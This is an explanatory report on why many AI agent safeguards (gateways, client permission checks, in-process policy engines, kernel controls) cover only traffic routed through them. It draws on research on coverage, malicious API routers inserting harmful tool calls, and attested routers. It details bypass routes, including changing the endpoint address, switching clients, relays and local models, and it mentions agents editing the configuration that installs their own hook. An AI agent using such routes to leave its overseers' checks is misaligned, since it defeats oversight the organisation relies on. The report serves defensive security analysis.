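# Oversight of AI tools that users can bypass by changing ordinary settings

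## What makes an AI safeguard optional for the user?

Organisations that let their staff use artificial intelligence at work usually add safeguards such as filters, approval steps, logs and checks against company policy. Many of these safeguards examine only the requests that a program on an employee's computer sends to them. The destination of those requests is often an ordinary setting, which the vendor documents and the user can change. The user can then bypass the safeguard, without attacking anything, by changing the setting or by switching to a program that was never set up to send requests through the safeguard.

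The gap matters most for agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser. A chatbot outside the safeguards can leak whatever someone pastes into it, but an agent can also delete a folder, install software or send a file, all with the privileges of the person who started it.

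### The path of one request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a test fails. The program on the laptop, here called the AI client, may be a code editor, a command-line agent or a desktop app. It sends the question, some code and a list of available tools to a server. The endpoint address, or base URL, determines which server receives them. The default is the model provider's own server. Anthropic documents a single variable, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, that points its coding agent, Claude Code, at a gateway instead. A gateway is a server between clients and models that applies policy and keeps logs.

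The model replies with text or a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model doesn't run the tool itself. Either the customer's code or the provider's servers run it and return the result to the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, shell and text-editor tools run in the user's application, while web search runs on the provider's infrastructure. For the failing test, the model outputs a shell call, and the client runs the test on the laptop and sends the output back with the next request. This repeats until the model produces an answer.

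A gateway on the route to the model handles the request to run a command, because that request is part of the model's reply. The command itself runs on the laptop and may open a database connection that bypasses the gateway. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026), a framework for measuring which actions a control checks, lists 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect. These include a call to a remote tool server, a call to a tool server on the same machine, a shell command, a direct network connection and a job that the agent hands to a scheduler for later. A check could be placed at any of five points along these paths.

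| Place of the check | What it can act on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| AI client | Prompts before they leave, tool calls before they run | The user, unless administrators manage the client's settings |
| Operating system | Programs starting, files opening, connections; little of their meaning | Whoever holds administrator rights on the machine |
| Network, including a gateway | Whatever traffic passes through it | The organisation, on its own network |
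| Provider | Requests that reach the provider, and tools that run there | The provider, with some settings left to the customer |
| Protected resource | Each attempt to read or change a database, code repository or mailbox | The owner of the resource |

### Deciding and enforcing

The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, names the two jobs involved in a check. A policy decision point decides whether to allow access, and a policy enforcement point carries out that decision when someone requests a protected resource. One gateway can do both jobs, or it can consult a policy server elsewhere. An organisation may therefore have excellent rules at its decision point but no enforcement point on the route an action takes.

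Researchers study how a control decides separately from whether actions reach it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) assumes that a control lies on an action's path and tests whether controls on different paths make the same decisions, whereas *guardscope* tests whether a control lies on the path at all. When a user reconfigures a tool, the path changes, so better rules have no effect on requests that no longer reach the control.

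Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, make a related distinction between voluntary and enforced compliance. Compliance is voluntary if the agent itself calls the policy check and can skip it. It is enforced if no action can execute without passing through the check, and they argue that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees. They are writing about agents that skip the check, but the distinction also applies to people who disconnect it. Kaptein and colleagues call a fail-closed design, in which the safeguard refuses an action whenever it cannot give a decision, the only acceptable default where regulation demands guarantees. However, a gateway that fails closed during an outage still cannot block requests that a client sends to another address.

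The standard for a check that users can't avoid is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel it commissioned worried that a malicious user with legitimate access might write programs to defeat the controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes the panel's solution, a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

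Anderson gave a Honeywell machine of the time as an example of failure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that confinement while handling input and output for the user, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the check did not solve the problem, because the system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and was far too large to verify.

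The principle of complete mediation, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated in 1975, generalizes the "always invoked" requirement. Under it, the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval is suspect.

Developers of agent controls now assess their own tools against these criteria. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) built a hook, a small program that the AI client runs before each tool call. They say the hook meets the "always invoked" requirement but is only partly tamper-proof, because an agent with a shell on the same machine can edit the configuration that installs it. They also acknowledge that an agent might invoke a tool by a path the hook does not cover, which seems to cast doubt on their claim that it is always invoked.

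### A firm of 1,000 people

Suppose a firm of 1,000 people runs a gateway that logs every prompt and answer it receives and refuses requests that contain customer records. Staff use several AI clients, and each client reaches the gateway only because its endpoint address points there. The firm's network lets laptops connect to any public server.

The imaginary firm's setup is largely realistic. The documentation of agentgateway, a gateway project, has a page on configuring Claude Code to route its requests through the gateway. Anthropic advises administrators that every developer machine needs the gateway's address and a credential. It says they can either push both through managed settings, which stops a developer's own shell setting from overriding the address, or give developers the values to enter themselves, as the firm chose to do.

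Under a rule in Anderson's report, if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs count as part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements as the rest of it. On the firm's laptops, the endpoint address determines whether the check happens, so by that reasoning the address is part of the safeguard. Administrators run the firm's gateway, which may be very well protected, and users cannot alter its logs. But the firm keeps the address in a settings file on each employee's machine.

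A developer who has only a gateway credential would presumably get an error from the provider after changing the address. But Anthropic notes that if the firm distributes the gateway address without a gateway credential, a developer's saved personal login stays active even while requests pass through the gateway. That login also works for requests sent directly to the provider.

Toyoda and colleagues call an action checked if its channel crosses an enforcement point, prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, blocks the channel, and bypassed if neither happens. The control may still decide wrongly about a checked action. At the firm, a request to any address other than the gateway's is bypassed.

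### Bypass by reconfiguration

Bypass by reconfiguration means avoiding a safeguard through a supported setting or a change of tool, without exploiting a flaw. At the firm, a user could do this by entering a new endpoint address, using a second code editor that isn't connected to the gateway, or running a model on the laptop. Canale and Soulis list routes through providers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, resellers that offer many models behind one address, relays that pass requests on under their own name, and local software that produces no external traffic. They write that most agents let the user switch between such routes by changing a single environment variable.

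Three better-known problems differ from this in what goes wrong.

- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The firm's gateway would still receive the prompt and log it.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an agent reads. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, a customer service agent retrieves a support ticket with planted instructions and discloses account data. The user has changed nothing, and every request may have passed through the gateway.
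- A software exploit uses a defect. Anderson's panel knew of several in Honeywell's operating system that let a programmer subvert its controls. A vendor can repair a defect once someone finds it.

When a user bypasses a check by reconfiguring the client, the vendor may have nothing to fix, because the client is working as its manual describes. The weakness is where the organisation put the check. NIST's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in internal controls, so the organisation arguably has one even if every product it uses is free of bugs. Injection can also cause reconfiguration, for example if a planted instruction leads an agent to change its own client's settings.

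### Who leaves the safeguard's reach

Canale and Soulis, whose detector looks for unapproved agents on Windows laptops, describe four actors.

The well-intentioned employee installs an agent to get more done, without asking the security team and often without knowing that a policy exists. The builder writes an agent, perhaps a short script that calls a model and runs commands, with no product name or installer. At the example firm, this agent would use the gateway only if the builder thought to include the gateway's address. The third actor is the agent itself, which can install packages, write scripts and configure other tools with its user's rights. The fourth, the evader, deliberately hides an agent, for instance in a virtual machine. Canale and Soulis do not design for the evader because, they argue, software on a laptop cannot stop a determined person who has administrator rights on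 it.

They consider the well-intentioned employee the most important by volume. They base this on research into shadow IT (technology used at work without the IT department's approval), where the people who adopt such tools are rarely malicious, rather than on a count of the four groups. The example firm still makes their judgement plausible, because an employee with no motive to evade the gateway can bypass it by using a laptop on which nobody entered its address. Anthropic tells developers that if Claude Code opens on its login screen, their organisation has not distributed a gateway credential and they should configure the connection themselves. A new employee who has never heard of the gateway will probably just log in. The same can happen with every new starter, replacement laptop and newly released editor.

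The term "non-cooperative user" has to cover anyone who does not keep their tools connected to the safeguard, whether from ignorance, convenience or intent. Anderson complained that the commercial systems of 1972 assumed a benign environment and had controls only against accidents and errors. The firm's gateway does not meet even that standard, because users can bypass it by accident.

### Two questions to ask of any safeguard

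Whether a safeguard is optional comes down to who controls the place where the check sits, and whether anything refuses traffic that avoids it.

An approval prompt inside an AI client fails on control if the user can switch it off. The firm's gateway does well on control because administrators run the server, but it fails on refusal because requests sent directly to a model provider still go through. Managed settings would stop the user from changing the address in one client, but not in a second client the user installs. If the firm added forced egress, network rules that block every outbound route except the approved one, direct requests from its office network would fail. Those rules might not cover a laptop on home Wi-Fi, and a model running on the laptop needs no outbound route.

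Claude Code provides a small, harmless example of the difference it makes when a network blocks direct connections. The client checks whether a feature called fast mode is available by contacting Anthropic's server directly, regardless of the configured endpoint address, so the check never appears in a gateway's logs. Anthropic warns that the feature can report a connectivity error on a network that blocks direct connections to that server. On the example firm's open network, the check succeeds.

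## How many agent safeguards depend on traffic being sent through them?

Most of the agent safeguards that researchers have classified check an action only if the user's software sends it to them, or only if the agent runs inside the program that holds the check. Toyoda and colleagues provide the fullest classification, which sorts 49 deployments of agents and controls by where the check sits. Twenty are gateways, and 14 of those are on networks that leave other routes open. The count isn't weighted by how many people use each system, so it doesn't give the share of real agent activity that goes unchecked.

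### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda and colleagues worked with two AI models, GLM-5.3 and ChatGPT 6.1-Sol, to draw up *guardscope*'s list of 15 paths from an agent's decision to its effect. The team and each model proposed a list and reviewed the others' before they settled on a final version. This procedure is sensible but doesn't prove that the list is complete. Some of the paths are separated by fine distinctions based on what a check can detect. For example, a command that finishes before the tool call returns is listed separately from a process that keeps running afterwards, because a check at the time of the call can't cover what the process does later.

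They then took eight designs from existing systems and worked out whether the action passes through a check for each of the 120 pairs of path and design. The table shows how many paths each design checks regardless of how it is deployed, and how many deployments use it. The kernel in the last row is the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file or a connection.

| Where the check sits | Paths checked, of 15 | Deployments, of 49 |
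|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 4 |
| Gateway for remote tool servers, other network routes open | 1 | 14 |
| The same gateway with forced egress | 1, and 1 prevented | 1 |
| Forced egress, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3, and 1 prevented | 5 |
| The AI client's own permission checks | 5 | 7 |
| The client's own checks plus a gateway | 5 | 5 |
| A policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | 11 |
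| The kernel | 13 | 2 |

The gateways in the table stand between AI clients and tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, usually over a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The imaginary firm of 1,000 people instead has a gateway that carries requests to models. Toyoda and colleagues put model-only proxies in the first row, presumably because the agents' actions happen elsewhere. By this measure, the firm's gateway checks none of its agents' actions.

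A plain tool gateway reliably checks one path, tool calls to a remote server over HTTP. Depending on the setup, it may check three more, such as calls from a helper agent that inherits the gateway's configuration. Forced egress doesn't add to what the gateway checks, but it blocks direct connections, so that path changes from bypassed to prevented. The client's own checks cover five paths: in-memory tools, commands the client runs, and tool calls over three kinds of connection. Putting a gateway in front of such a client doesn't add a sixth, because the gateway only receives calls the client has already checked.

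Every design except the kernel-level one misses five paths: operations that the client's process performs directly on files or the network, traffic through a helper program on the same machine, jobs left with a scheduler, processes that outlive their tool call, and requests that a tool server sends back to the client. Combining client checks with gateways doesn't cover any of them. The first path is debatable because Toyoda and colleagues illustrate it with Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files, which run in response to a tool call. The client's permission check could presumably intercept that call, even if it never intercepts the file operation.

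None of the eight designs puts the check at the protected resource. A database that requires its own credential can reject an unauthorised change whichever of the 15 paths the request took. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) does include such a layer, proposing one central decision that network, identity, endpoint and data controls carry out together. "Bypasses every design below the kernel" therefore refers only to the designs on this list.

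A check in the kernel covers 13 paths, but it can observe only file paths, network addresses and the history of processes, not which tool or session an operation belongs to. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built *ActPlane*, a control that enforces rules in the kernel. To find out which rules people want, they studied the instruction files for agents in 64 popular software projects. Of the 1,361 rules, 29% concerned a single event that the operating system can observe, and 16% concerned a sequence of events or a flow of data. Another 38% required reading the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't do, and 17% were about reasoning, communication or style. A kernel control that covered nearly every path could therefore still enforce fewer than half of the rules.

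### Testing the predictions

*guardscope* has a static stage and an empirical one. In the static stage, Toyoda and colleagues review a control's source code using a fixed checklist. For each path, the checklist lists what the control would have to intercept and which code counts as evidence that it does. The verdict is checkable, not checkable, conditional or uncertain.

In the empirical stage, Toyoda and colleagues run the control. A script replays 15 fixed actions through a real AI client, with no language model involved, so that every run contains the same actions. Before the count starts, the script sends an action that the loaded policy must refuse, and it continues only if the refusal takes effect and appears in the control's log. Without that step, a gateway that had not finished starting up would look like one that actions can bypass. A separate sensor records what happens in the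 kernel, and they check the control's log against that record, which they treat as the truth. If the sensor recorded an action and the control logged no decision about it, they count the action as bypassed. If the control logged a refusal, they check that the action left no trace in the kernel.

The researchers ran all eight designs with a client called Pi. Repeating the plain-gateway design with another client, OpenClaw, gave the same counts. Seven of the 15 actions are tool calls, some to a remote server and some to a server on the same machine. The other eight write files, start processes, access credentials or open network connections without a tool call. The plain gateway made decisions only about the remote tool calls. When the researchers added forced egress, the network also blocked two direct connections, and the kernel record confirmed that both failed. Checks in the client, with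 or without a gateway, covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions.

Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane for the kernel design. It checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and killing one process as it started. It missed all seven tool calls because none of its hooks (the points where it monitors the system) covered them, and it missed one direct connection because of a documented gap. Toyoda and colleagues say that their runs confirmed the predictions under every design. That seems generous here, since they had predicted that the kernel design would check both kinds of tool call. Their explanation is that the predictions describe what a control in the kernel could check, while an actual control checks only what its developers have hooked.

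ActPlane and the client's own checks each covered seven of the 15 actions, with no overlap, so together they might have covered 14. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining the two layers but did not run them together.

The result also shows that a claim of complete coverage may apply only to the paths a safeguard is configured to check. Zheng and colleagues argue that enforcement must happen in the operating system to cover all execution paths, but they promise only that ActPlane checks every event that reaches a configured hook. *Metis* (2026), a design for a layer that approves an agent's actions as it runs, rightly concludes from this problem that a gate "must report which effect paths it actually mediates".

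The 15 actions in the runs exercise only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table's middle column rests on reasoning about designs. Coverage and effectiveness can also differ a good deal. On a benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. Nobody could have predicted that figure from seven checked actions out of 15.

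### Counting the deployments

Four of the 49 deployments have no check, which leaves 45 that do. Besides the 20 gateways, five combine a gateway with the client's own checks, again without forced egress. If those are included, 19 of 25 deployments with a gateway leave direct routes open. Another 18 have their check only in the client or in the agent's process, and two have it in the kernel. (Toyoda and colleagues mention only one kernel entry in their text, but their table lists two.)

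The count of 14 out of 20 may be too low. The design with local tool servers behind the gateway includes forced egress by definition, but the entries under it, such as Docker's MCP gateway, describe only how local tools connect. The network around the product determines whether the other routes are closed. The table lists agentgateway three times, as a plain gateway, behind forced egress and with local tools attached. Microsoft's gateway appears once, as a plain gateway, but is marked as suitable for all three designs. A firm therefore can't tell from a product's name which design it belongs to.

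The entries come from a review of the literature and of well-known products, so they are not a random sample, and several are research prototypes. At most seven entries are marked as having been run. Toyoda and colleagues classified the rest from source code and documentation.

A plain gateway covers only one path to an agent's tools, which matters because agents seem unlikely to reach nearly all their tools remotely. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 341 MCP clients and found that 339 could connect to a tool server on the same machine, while 95 supported the current standard for remote connections over HTTP. Almost any client could therefore run tools locally, where the traffic would not pass through a plain gateway. The figures date from August 2025 and measure what clients support, not how people use them, and many clients also supported an older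 way of connecting remotely.

### What this implies for users

The researchers kept the client connected to the control in every run. They measured what an agent can do outside a control's view when the user cooperates, and did not study users' choices. But the same reasoning about paths suggests that a control would also miss any traffic that a user routed around it by changing the client's settings.

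With a plain gateway, a client that lacks the gateway's address sends nothing to it, so the one reliable path is lost as well. This applies to all 14 deployments in the second row, at least for agents that users run themselves. A check built into the client no longer applies when the user opens a different client, which has only its own checks. This is true of the 23 deployments with a check in the client or the agent's process. By this inference, 37 of the 45 deployments with a check have none that still applies after a user switches clients.

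Some of the 37 are less exposed. A library that screens prompts can run inside an application on the organisation's servers, where staff can't remove it, though they can still use another application. The six deployments listed in the table as behind forced egress should block direct connections from a new client, as long as the computer is on that network.

ActPlane enforces its rules in the kernel, which every program on the machine goes through, but it applies them only to an agent's process and whatever that process starts. An agent that the user launched separately would presumably fall outside the rules unless an administrator had set them up to catch it. ActPlane also relies on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that eBPF has limited availability on macOS and Windows. Toyoda and colleagues tested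 on Linux servers, and even there ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

### Why designers disagree about checks inside the agent

Zou and colleagues argue for AgentKernel, a proposed operating-system layer for agents, on the grounds that existing controls are opt-in. Many of these controls are libraries that a developer imports into the agent's own program. The agent and the policy engine then share one process, and any code in that process can in principle alter the policy, skip the check or call a tool directly. Zou and colleagues contrast a software library, which a program may or may not call, with a kernel, which every program has to go through.

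Some tracing tools record only the functions a developer has marked for tracing. OpenFang, a system for running agents, checks every message to the agents it hosts. When an agent hosted elsewhere connects to it, OpenFang has no control over that agent's model calls, memory or tools. In much the same way, a firm's gateway has no control over an employee's unapproved agent.

Their main target is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. At launch, Microsoft (2026) said the toolkit's policy engine "intercepts every agent's action before execution". Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* is more modest. It calls the toolkit application-layer middleware rather than operating-system isolation, and advises customers to add containers and network policies underneath. It also warns that if a developer connects the engine but forgets to load any policies, the engine allows everything by default,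 while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". Every action might then pass through the enforcement point without any rule applying to it.

Zou and colleagues describe the toolkit's engine as a library in the agent's process, whereas Toyoda and colleagues ran it as a gateway. Both descriptions can be accurate, because where the engine runs depends on how the customer deploys it.

AgentKernel's guarantees also hold only if the agent must go through it to reach models, tools and storage. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps other credentials or another connection, and they leave it to whoever deploys the system to prevent that. They allow AgentKernel to run as an embedded library, provided it remains the only route. A laptop whose owner can install a second agent and log in with a personal account fails that condition. Zou and colleagues haven't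 yet tested the system's security under realistic workloads, so the case for it rests on its architecture.

Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, ranks the same placements in almost the reverse order. Wang's system records who authorised each important action, whether a person approved it and how it ended, and it has to work with many kinds of agent software. Wang rates how deeply the system can intervene through each type of connection. Code embedded in the agent's software and hooks around its tool calls are "strong", a gateway is "moderate", and an observer that receives reports afterwards is "weak".

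Wang gives embedded code the top rating, while Zou and colleagues consider it the easiest placement to skip, because they are rating different things. Wang rates how early and how fully a control can act on an action that reaches it. Embedded code scores well because it can pause a tool call, wait for approval and record the outcome. Zou and colleagues rate whether the agent, or other code beside it, can avoid the control, which is easier when the control runs in the same process as the code it is meant to restrain. A buyer who saw only Wang's word "strong" could easily take it to mean that the control is hard to bypass. Neither rating was designed to account for a user who replaces the whole program.

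Wang also measures how complete the records are, by dividing the number of action stages that were reported by the number that should have been. Across 96 test cases the result was 52%, because some of the agent software could report only after the fact. However, the calculation covers only actions that the system already knows about. A client that nobody had connected to the system would add no expected reports, so the score would stay at 52% however many people used that client.

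### A formula for coverage

An honest figure for coverage has to include the use that never arrives:

**share of actions checked = share of use routed to the safeguard × share of routed actions that cross its enforcement point**

The first share depends on what users do, and it needs to be measured in actions rather than people. *guardscope* is a way to study the second share.

Suppose the firm of 1,000 people adds a gateway for tool calls, and its staff's agents perform 100,000 actions a week (all numbers here are invented). Fifty developers move to an editor that nobody has connected to the gateway, and because they run agents all day, they account for 30,000 of those actions. The firm could truthfully report that 95% of its staff use connected clients, but only 70% of actions take place in those clients. Suppose 40% of those 70,000 actions are tool calls that cross the gateway, and the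 rest are file edits, local commands and other actions that don't. The gateway then checks 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% of all actions.

If the firm adds checks in the connected clients so that 80% of routed actions cross an enforcement point, the total doubles to 56%. Better checks can't raise the total above 70% while the fifty developers remain disconnected. If the firm only reconnects those developers, the total rises to 40%, assuming that their agents do the same mix of work as everyone else's. In the original case, the gateway's log would contain 28,000 decisions a week and no record of the other 72,000 actions.

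A count of paths doesn't give the second share, because one path in 15 may carry far more or less than 7% of actions. An agent that does all its work through remote tools might send nearly everything through a plain gateway, while one that mostly edits files on a laptop might send almost nothing through it. The seven actions in 15 that ActPlane checked also reflect the mix of actions in a test script. The formula also doesn't give the share of harmful actions that a safeguard stops, which depends on whether the safeguard's decisions are right and which routes the harmful actions take.

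A short search found no census of agent safeguards weighted by actual use, so there are no real numbers to put into the formula. The nearest study is *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which weights MCP tools by monthly downloads. It could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool servers to download figures, and downloads record installations, not tool calls. It also doesn't cover the safeguards around the tools.

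Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* uses records of model calls from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers. Over 70% of the organisations used three or more models. Datadog recommends managing them through gateways, but it doesn't report what share of calls goes through one. Even if it did, the figure would cover only the calls that customers send to Datadog.

Surveys count organisations or teams. TechInformed reports research by the security company Check Point in which 24% of organisations had no access controls specific to AI and 22% relied solely on software installed on employees' devices. Zuplo, which sells gateways, quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 70% of software teams building applications on several models will use AI gateways by 2028, up from 25%. A team would presumably count towards the 70% if it sent one application's traffic through a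 gateway, even if its developers also called models directly from their laptops.

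## What is lost when a user changes the endpoint address or the code editor?

Changing the endpoint address removes the safeguards on the route to the model. Changing the editor removes the safeguards built into the old editor, and often those on the route too, because the new editor has its own address setting.

### Why clients let users set the address

The address setting lets an organisation connect a gateway. Companies that buy a model through a cloud platform instead of from its developer also use it. Anthropic gives Claude Code separate address settings for gateways in front of Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform, Microsoft Foundry and Anthropic's own service on Amazon's cloud. Testers need the setting too. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) pointed four coding agents at their own server, which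 recorded and replayed the traffic, without having to modify any of the agents.

If a vendor fixed the endpoint address permanently, users could not bypass a gateway by changing it, but customers could not connect a gateway either. Vendors usually compromise by letting administrators lock the address through managed settings.

When the user controls the endpoint address, a client can stop using the gateway without anyone intending it. According to Anthropic, an address entered in a terminal window lasts only for that session, never reaches an editor opened from the desktop, and doesn't reliably reach agents running in the background. Developers who build agents with Anthropic's TypeScript kit can lose the address if they give the agent any environment settings of their own, because those replace all the inherited ones. The Python kit adds them to the inherited settings instead.

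The developer may not notice that requests have stopped going through the gateway. Claude Code keeps a personal login saved while a gateway credential is active, and returns to that login once the credential is gone. If the gateway address is also gone, requests go straight to Anthropic and the answers look the same as before.

Some users also have a reason to disconnect that is unrelated to oversight. Claude Code's Remote Control feature, which pairs a running session with the user's account, needs a personal login and doesn't work through a gateway. Anthropic tells users who want the feature back to log in and remove the gateway's credential and address. If a developer at the imaginary firm of 1,000 people did this, none of the prompts from those sessions would appear in the firm's log.

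### Where the requests go instead

Suppose a developer at the firm asks an agent to repair an import script and includes a few customer records as test data. The gateway would block the request and log it. If the client sends the request to any other address, the gateway can't block it, log it or apply any spending limit. The new destination affects who else can read the records and what the provider can still check.

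| New destination | Who can read the request | Whose terms cover it | What the provider can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider, through a personal account | The provider | The developer's own agreement | The request, linked to the developer's account |
| An aggregator, which resells many providers' models | The aggregator and the provider it selects | The aggregator's terms with the developer, and the provider's with the aggregator | The request, linked to the aggregator's account |
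| A relay, which passes requests on under its own address | The relay and whoever it forwards to | Whatever terms the relay offers | Whatever the relay forwards, linked to the relay's account |

The middle two columns matter most for the customer records. The firm may have negotiated how long the provider can keep its data and whether the provider can train models on that data, but those terms cover the firm's account. A personal account has its own terms, which can change with the subscription. In *Impossible to hide secret*, a study of Reddit posts about AI coding tools, Akhond, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) quote a user who complained that an automatic switch to a free plan had allowed all their data to be used for model training.

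Some of the provider's own checks still apply if the same model answers. The model is still trained to refuse certain requests, and any misuse monitoring on the provider's servers continues, but the provider may no longer know whose requests it is monitoring. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how an API router, their term for any such intermediary, picks an account from a pool it manages and attaches that account's credential to the request. If the provider suspended that account for abuse, the suspension would affect the router and all its customers. The firm's settings for its own account with the provider would not apply to these requests.

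Claude Code has one check that doesn't depend on the endpoint address. Before its web tool fetches a page, the client checks with Anthropic's server that the domain is safe, even when model requests go through a gateway. This check would presumably still run if model requests went to a relay, unless someone turned it off in the settings.

If a developer changed the endpoint address, the gateway would record fewer requests and lower costs. This could look like a saving, even though the spending had moved to the developer's credit card or expense claim.

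The provider is the least risky of the three destinations for the content of the traffic, since no new party can read or alter it. A relay is the most uncertain. Xie and colleagues point out that a client cannot tell whether a router returned the provider's exact reply or a substitute. A developer who selects a model by name at a relay therefore can't be sure that the answer came from that model, with its safety training.

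### When the router alters the reply

Encryption doesn't hide traffic from a router, because the client's encrypted connection ends there and the router opens a second one to the provider. The router therefore holds the prompts, the model's replies and the results of tool calls as plain text, including any passwords or keys in them. A company gateway has the same access, which lets it filter customer records. Fu and colleagues recount that in March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, appeared on a public software repository and stole credentials. An approved gateway therefore needs protection too, but the firm at least chooses who runs it.

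A dishonest router can also run commands on the laptop, because an agent's client runs the tool calls it finds in a reply. Fu and colleagues cite a measurement study of 428 routers in which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them. These percentages don't reflect how much traffic each router carried.

Fu and colleagues then tested what happens when an agent receives an altered reply. They ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen families on three bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real problem reports on GitHub. For each task, they recorded an ordinary run and replayed the same replies in later runs, so that any difference came from their alteration and not from chance. In each of these later runs, they altered one reply to carry a harmful tool call.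 They had written 400 such calls by hand, divided equally between running malicious code, writing faulty code, leaking private data and introducing compromised software packages. Across the three tasks, this made 1,200 runs per configuration. They also varied how well they disguised the alteration, from a crude replacement of the reply to one whose explanation matched the harmful action.

None of the four agents blocked any harmful calls. This is unsurprising in the main test, where Fu and colleagues had set every agent to approve actions without asking. More tellingly, the agents also blocked nothing in restricted modes. Claude Code was tested in its planning mode, which is supposed to be read-only, and in a mode with automatic review; Codex in Auto mode; Cursor in Auto-review; and OpenCode in its planning mode.

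Fu and colleagues explain that Claude Code's planning mode keeps the agent read-only through instructions to the model. Those instructions have no effect on a tool call that the router inserts, because the call did not come from the model. Automatic review is vulnerable because the client sends its review requests to the same address as its other requests. A user who changes that address may therefore lose a safeguard inside the client as well as the one on the network, even if the client's permission settings stay the same.

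The tests of added defences support this explanation. Fu and colleagues gave Claude Code an extra reviewer, a model called directly from its provider. The reviewer stopped between 39% and 64% of the harmful calls, depending on the reviewing model and the disguise. An allowlist of permitted web domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44%. Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30% to 44% of the calls blocked by the allowlist and 9% to 53% of those blocked by the reviewers. The reviewers never examined edits to existing files, which accounted for 49 of the 400 harmful calls.

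A developer might not notice the alteration from the results. Under its crudest form, Claude Code's task completion rate fell by less than one percentage point with the two DeepSeek models and by about seven points with Kimi and Qwen.

Fu and colleagues excluded Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, because they wanted to measure automated behaviour. The study therefore did not test a safeguard that many developers would count on. In their example run, the inserted command had nothing to do with the bug the agent was fixing, so a developer who read it might well have refused. A result of zero across all the modes tested does not mean that human approval would fail. The percentages for the added defences are also specific to this set-up, which used only three tasks and hand-written attacks.

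### Attested routers

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a router that its operator cannot read or alter. It relies on a hardware enclave, a region of a processor that isolates a program even from the operating system and the machine's owner. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a cryptographic fingerprint of that program.

Before the client sends any text, a small program running alongside it requests the attestation and compares the fingerprint with that of published, audited code. If they match, the encrypted connection runs from the client into the enclave. The enclave's code passes the request to one of a fixed set of providers and returns the reply, changing neither. The operator still handles logins, accounts and billing, and can see token counts and timing, but never sees the conversation.

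Xie and colleagues report that their system blocked four kinds of router attack that all succeeded against an ordinary router. The code that handles the text is only 851 lines long, and the relay adds about six milliseconds to a request. They exclude physical attacks on the processor and attacks that infer secrets from its behaviour from their scope. Attestation proves only which code is running, so someone still has to audit that code.

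Fu and colleagues want providers to give clients a way to verify that a reply is the one the provider produced. That would expose altered tool calls, but the router could still read everything in the request. Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS to work without providers' help, because router operators can't assume that providers will build new systems for them.

Neither remedy restores the oversight the firm loses when an employee changes the address. Attestation protects users who run the verifying program and insist on a match, but someone who enters the address of an ordinary relay does neither. An organisation could require the check, as Xie and colleagues suggest, but it would need a way to enforce it on each client.

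AEGIS also conflicts with the firm's own safeguards. It keeps the operator from reading prompts, but the firm's gateway has to read them to block prompts that contain customer records. If the firm adopted AEGIS as its gateway, it could still count tokens but would lose its log of prompts and answers. Moving the filter into the enclave might solve this, but there would be more code to audit and the router would no longer pass everything through.

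### Rules that belong to one product

Many rules about what an agent may do are stored in the settings of a single product. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) notes that each AI coding tool may have its own configuration, permissions and connections to other systems. The table compares three products. It lists the file locations that Canale and Soulis compiled from vendors' documentation in November 2026 and the modes that Fu and colleagues tested.

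| Product | User's list of tool servers | Mode that runs actions without asking | More restricted modes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | .claude.json | bypassPermissions | plan, acceptEdits, auto |
| Codex | .codex/config.toml | Full Access | Auto |
| Cursor | .cursor/mcp.json | Run Everything | Auto-review |

Removing a risky tool server from Cursor's list does not remove it from Codex's. Lists can also belong to a project and be shared with its code, but Canale and Soulis give two different file names for these, one of them specific to VS Code. Permission modes also differ between products. Claude Code and Codex both have a mode called "auto", but Fu and colleagues compared modes only within each product because the permission mechanisms differ so much. A company rule that staff must use "auto" would therefore have different effects in the two tools.

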